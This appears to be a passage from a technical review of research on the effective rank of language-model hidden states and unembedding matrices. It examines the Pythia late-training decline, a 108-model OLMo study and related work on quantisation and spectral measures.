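Retrieval research gives a reason to be cautious about judging a model by its last layer. In *ShiftRAG*, Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) report that the token vectors of models like Gemma 2 point in increasingly similar directions in the deeper layers, which lowers their effective rank. They argue that this blurs the fine distinctions needed to tell a relevant document from a misleading one. Models trained for both retrieval and text generation had an even lower effective rank than Gemma 2.

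To counter this, Ko and colleagues add a penalty during training. They compute the cosine similarity between each pair of token vectors in the last few layers and average the squares, counting each token's similarity to itself as zero. With two tokens, the penalty is 0 if their vectors are perpendicular, 0.125 if their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 0.5 if they are identical. The complete system retrieved documents and answered questions better than earlier ones, but this can't be credited to higher rank alone, because the system also uses a new retrieval loss and passes information from the retrieval stage to the answering stage as extra vectors.

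This finding and the recovery of entropy in the last layers may describe different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Entropy recovers because vector lengths become more equal, while Ko and colleagues study the vectors' directions. As the marker's vector loses its dominance, the other tokens' vectors can still point in similar directions. Measuring one model with and without the marker, and with and without rescaling the vectors, would separate the two effects.

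The retrieval results also suggest that a model's task can cause low rank in its final layers. Predicting the next token and separating similar documents require different arrangements of the same information. A generative model could therefore have a lower rank in its last layer than an embedding model and still contain as much knowledge.

### What a layer's rank can show about one fact

Effective rank cannot show whether a layer contains a particular fact. Suppose each row of a matrix is the last-layer hidden state for one of 1,000 questions about capital cities. Swapping the rows for France and Japan leaves every singular value unchanged, and therefore also the rank, effective rank, stable rank and entropy. But with the swapped vectors, a model that had known both capitals would answer "Tokyo" for France and "Paris" for Japan. Knowing the capitals consists of matching each question to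 the right vector, and none of these measures depends on that matching.

A fact can also lie in a direction too weak to change the effective rank much. If a layer has an effective rank of 100 by the squared version, adding a perpendicular direction with 0.01% of the variance raises it only to about 100.06. A probe could still find the fact if little else varied along that direction.

Measures over groups of questions can be slightly more informative. A difference in effective rank between questions that a model can and can't answer, with equal lengths and the marker excluded, would suggest that the model processes the two groups differently. But it wouldn't identify the facts responsible, and it could come from vocabulary or subject matter.

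A very low exact rank can limit which answers a model gives. If the vectors entering the unembedding matrix were all exact multiples of one vector, at most two tokens could ever be the most probable, one for positive multiples and one for negative, so the model could not name a thousand capitals. An effective rank near one does not impose this limit, because the weak directions can still separate the answers.

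## Testing effective rank on 108 language models trained for the purpose

Every prediction a language model makes passes through its unembedding matrix, so a fall in rank there could do more harm than one in the middle layers. Studies of the Pythia models linked such a fall to small models getting worse late in training. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues tested the link by training 108 small models under different settings. They found that the matrix's effective rank mostly reflects the training settings and doesn't reliably predict performance, though their results don't rule out that it matters in larger models.

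### The case from the Pythia models

The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the last hidden state. If the vocabulary has 50,304 tokens and the hidden state has 64 entries, the matrix contains about 3.2 million numbers but has a rank of at most 64. A model this narrow therefore sets the scores of all 50,304 tokens by varying 64 numbers.

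In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue that small models have too few directions to model real text. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters predicted their own training data worse at the end of training than earlier. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last. The singular values of the small models' unembedding matrices grew more equal until they were nearly uniform. Then, at about the same time as the decline in performance, the largest abruptly became much larger than the rest. The matrices of larger models stayed more stable.

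Godey and colleagues also froze several models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. They also tabulated which tokens follow each four-token sequence in real text. Halving the error of a low-rank approximation to that table took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. On this account, a small model uses all its directions, still can't match the variety of real text, and eventually collapses.

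The argument is weakest in linking the intervention to the collapse, because they involve different kinds of rank. The intervention limited exact rank, so the new matrices had fewer directions. In the collapse, effective rank fell because one direction became much stronger, but the weaker directions remained. The intervention shows that a low-rank unembedding matrix hurts performance, but not that one dominated by a single direction does. Godey and colleagues also acknowledge that they could follow the decline in only one family of models, and that it may not occur in every small model.

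The decline also appears when the models are retrained. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest Pythia models nine more times each, with new random starting weights and a new data order. Accuracy dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps at every size except 410 million parameters. But all these runs used Pythia's architecture and settings, so we can't tell from them whether either one causes the decline.

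*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) looked at the attention and MLP matrices of Pythia models instead. Layers whose matrices had a higher effective rank relative to their size tended to settle into their final behaviour earlier. The paper describes this result as purely correlational.

### The 108 models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained models based on OLMo's design in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters. All had six layers, and their hidden states had between 64 and 768 entries. They trained the models on the Pile, the same text collection used for Pythia.

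For each model size, the experiments started from a baseline and changed one setting at a time. Batch size ranged from 32 to 512 sequences, weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5, and the amount of training text from 8 to 128 billion tokens. The learning rate and how far it fell by the end of training also varied. The paper reports effective rank as a percentage of the model's width.

There may be fewer than 108 different models. The paper lists the same baseline setting in all five groups of experiments, so unless the researchers retrained the baseline for each group, there are only 14 different models per size, or 84 in total.

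The models are also smaller than their labels suggest. The paper describes the sizes as excluding the vocabulary matrices, but the six layers of width 64 in the "4-million-parameter" model contain well under half a million parameters, so nearly all of its parameters must be in those matrices.

### Similar loss at very different ranks

The best models often had a high effective rank, but the worst models were not the ones with the lowest. Effective rank also varied widely among models of the same size with similar loss, from about 40% to 80% for 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% for 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

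Kulkarni and colleagues computed rank correlations between effective rank and loss, then partial correlations, which account for the training settings. A negative value means that higher effective rank goes with lower loss.

| Where they measured the loss | Correlation with effective rank | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Unfamiliar text (computer code) | −0.67 | −0.13 |
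| Mathematical web pages, after fine-tuning on them | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Text like the training data, after fine-tuning on code | −0.59 | −0.18 |
| Text like the training data, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 |

Controlling for the settings removes most of the correlation, and only the last partial correlation is statistically significant. (Another table in the paper gives −0.26 for the first row, without explanation.) Adding effective rank did not improve a prediction based on model size, training compute and the number of tokens.

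Loss on familiar text predicted loss on unfamiliar text much better than effective rank did. The two losses were almost linearly related, while models with very different effective ranks did about equally well. Anyone who can measure a model's loss therefore has little reason to use rank instead.

The partial correlations are weaker evidence about causes. If small batches harm a model by lowering its rank, controlling for batch size removes that harm from the calculation, and rank will seem not to matter. The near-zero values show that rank adds little information once the settings are known, but the settings could still act partly through rank. Cases where rank and performance move in opposite directions are more informative, and the settings produced several.

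### How training settings change the rank

| Change | Effect on effective rank | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mostly in smaller models | Improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worsens in the smallest models, improves in larger ones if moderate |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Improves in smaller models, worsens in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Worsens |
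| More training text, usually in larger batches | Rises | Improves |
| Same matrix for input and output tokens | Rises | Worsens slightly at 4 and 28 million parameters, improves slightly at 75 million |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because of common tokens. Words like "the" occur in every batch, so their updates repeatedly push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. Updates from rare tokens are occasional and inconsistent. A large batch averages over more text and contains more rare tokens. Weight decay keeps any one direction from growing too strong.

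Another reason could be that models with large batches took fewer steps. With 8 billion tokens, a batch of 32 sequences gives about 122,000 steps, while a batch of 512 gives about 7,600. Effective rank is high before training. In a random 50,304 × 768 matrix, the largest singular value is only about 1.3 times the smallest, so effective rank is more than 99% of the maximum. A model that has taken few steps may keep much of that initial effective rank.

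However, the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on 128 billion tokens in batches of 512 took about as many steps as the baseline but still had a higher rank. They had also seen 16 times as much text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size either.

Weight decay can have opposite effects on the rank of different matrices. Stronger weight decay raised the rank of the unembedding matrix here, but earlier work cited in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that it lowers the rank of attention layers.

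### A small model that doesn't get worse

To find out whether low rank causes the late decline, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The two architectures differ only in how the attention and MLP blocks are arranged. In Pythia, both blocks receive the same input and the model adds their outputs. In OLMo, the MLP block comes after the attention block and can use its output.

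| Model | Effective rank | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Drops sharply | Rises |
| OLMo-14M, same training conditions | Does not collapse | Does not rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens in batches of 32 | Falls gradually to a much lower level | Does not rise |

The third model shows that a small model can have a low effective rank without getting worse, so low rank alone is not enough to cause the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that low rank is not necessary for the decline. Showing this would require a model that gets worse while its rank stays high, and none of these three models does.

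The third model differs from Pythia-14M in training data as well as rank. It saw 8 billion tokens instead of about 300 billion, although it took a similar number of training steps (about 122,000 compared with 143,000). Perhaps it would have declined with more training. An abrupt fall in rank might also be harmful where a gradual one is not, because a gradual fall gives the rest of the network time to adapt.

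Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel arrangement of Pythia's blocks as a cause of the decline. They also found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M was much higher than in their OLMo models. One could test these explanations by training Pythia-14M with its blocks in sequence, or by limiting its largest singular value from shortly before the decline begins. If limiting the singular value prevented the fall in rank but not the decline, the fall in rank could not be the cause of the decline. Using several random seeds would make either test more convincing, since the OLMo models have not had the repeated runs that Pythia has.

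*Lost in Backpropagation* proves that hidden states with only two entries are enough, in principle, to give the most likely next token its correct probability in every context. This helps explain how a model can do well with so few strong directions. If the tokens' rows are points spaced evenly around a circle, a hidden state pointing towards one token gives that token the highest score, and making the hidden state longer raises the token's probability. A real model would struggle to learn this arrangement, because with 50,304 points on the circle, neighbouring tokens would be very hard to tell apart. But that limit would come from learning and precision, not from what the matrix can express.

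### Fine-tuning, forgetting and quantisation

Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately on Python code and on mathematical web pages. The models that learned best tended to have a high effective rank, but many others with equal or higher rank learned much less. The loss before fine-tuning didn't reliably predict the results either.

The loss on text like the original training data, measured again afterwards to check for forgetting, was similar for all the models, whatever their initial rank. The models with low weight decay, which had the most collapsed matrices, tended to do best. If low rank meant that a model had stored little or stored it precariously, we would expect those models to do worst.

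Pre-training loss is also an incomplete guide to fine-tuning in larger models. Han and colleagues varied weight decay in models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had its lowest pre-training loss with a weight decay of 0.1, but did best after fine-tuning with 0.3. In four of the five groups of models they studied, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pre-training loss, and in the fifth the two were equal.

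Effective rank was most useful for predicting damage from quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Among the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as pre-quantisation rank decreased. Models with very low weight decay performed well before quantisation despite their extremely low rank, but quantisation damaged them badly. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million.

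A plausible reason is that rounding destroys small differences when a few directions are very strong. Suppose stored values must be whole numbers and two tokens have entries of 6.2 and 5.8. Both round to 6, which erases the difference between the tokens. If the shared part were small, the same number of bits could cover a narrower range in finer steps. This explanation assumes that the researchers quantised the unembedding matrix, but common implementations of their method, GPTQ, leave it at full precision. If theirs did too, the damage must have occurred in other matrices that low weight decay also affects.

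### Other measures of geometry

Effective rank depends only on singular values, so Kulkarni and colleagues also tried measures that use the directions of the rows. The average cosine similarity between pairs of rows was usually high when effective rank was low, but it was also high in some models with a high effective rank. Isotropy, which here compares how strongly the rows align with their most and least common directions, was close to 0.5 in most models and changed mainly with weight decay. Its partial correlation with loss on familiar text was −0.28, slightly stronger than for effective rank, but it weakened to −0.16 on unfamiliar text.

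They also measured the effective rank of the last-layer hidden states at each text's final token, the same kind of representation that Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed through training. This rank varied much less between training settings than that of the unembedding matrix. Across all the models, a higher rank in the hidden states went with a higher loss (a correlation of 0.77), whereas a higher rank in the unembedding matrix went with a lower loss. Controlling for training settings changed the hidden-state correlation to −0.12. The sign of a raw correlation can therefore depend on the part of the model measured and the models compared.

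### Evidence from larger models

The relationship might be stronger in larger models. Kulkarni and colleagues computed partial correlations separately for each model size and found 0.02 at 4 million parameters, about −0.25 at 16 to 40 million, and −0.48 at 75 million. Only the last was statistically significant. They suggest that their larger batches were too large for the smallest models, which kept a high rank but performed poorly. The trend could still be due to chance, because there were only 18 observations per size, or fewer if the baselines are duplicates.

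No one seems to have repeated the experiment on the unembedding matrices of much larger models, but several studies address parts of it. *Lost in Backpropagation*, which Godey also co-wrote, varies exact rank directly by comparing eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differ only in the rank of the unembedding matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model took 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion, about 16 times as many.

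The paper attributes this to the gradient. During training, the error signal has one entry per vocabulary token and must pass back through the unembedding matrix to reach the other layers. In five families of trained models, the signal lost 95–99% of its length on the way. To separate this problem from a lack of expressive power, the researchers invented a language where every text repeats a single token. A model with a width of 576 could in principle represent it perfectly, but had more trouble learning it as the vocabulary grew, and failed at 131,072 tokens with every learning rate they tried. This strengthens Godey and colleagues' original claim that narrow models are at a disadvantage, but attributes the disadvantage to how well the rest of the network can learn through the matrix rather than to what the matrix can express. These results don't show that a low effective rank has the same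 effect as a narrow width.

Evidence from directly lowering effective rank suggests the opposite, though for different matrices. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) adds a penalty during training that makes singular values less even. In a 257-million-parameter model, it cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by only 1.10%. The average excludes the unembedding matrix, so testing the Pythia claim would require applying the same penalty there.

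Other work finds some predictive value in geometry. Shivagunde and colleagues used 90 checkpoints of models with 60 to 350 million parameters to predict average scores on 11 tasks, including common sense, reading and grammar. For a model size left out of the fitting, predictions from validation loss alone had a correlation of 0.873 with the true scores. Eight geometric measures alone gave 0.498, and adding them to validation loss gave 0.913. The measures covered attention and MLP matrices and the shape of the loss around each model, so the gain can't be credited to effective rank. The gain may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers had picked measures whose correlations with the scores had the same sign at all three sizes, including the size left out.

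*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) is more favourable to spectral measures. It examines how well models in 15 groups, defined by architecture and type of training, cope with unfamiliar data. In 13 groups, the best spectral measure of the weights predicted this at least as well as model size did. But the direction of the relationship varied between groups. The correlation was −0.89 for protein models trained to fill in missing parts and +0.82 for those trained to predict what comes next. Such measures may therefore help compare models of the same type.

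### Loss is a weak test of factual knowledge

Nearly all the results for the 108 models are losses averaged over every token in a text. Most tokens depend on grammar, common phrases and the immediate context. Suppose one token in 500 requires the model to recall a fact. If one model gave each of those tokens half the probability that another did, and the two were otherwise identical, its average loss would be only 0.0014 higher, far too little to notice in this study. So two models with nearly equal losses could know quite different numbers of facts, and the experiment wouldn't show whether the one with the higher rank knew more.

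These models were probably too small to test whether rank tracks factual knowledge. The 75-million-parameter baseline had a loss of 4.62 on familiar text, equivalent to choosing among about 100 equally likely tokens at every step. The test would require models that were trained on the same text and have learned many facts, along with questions about facts in that text.
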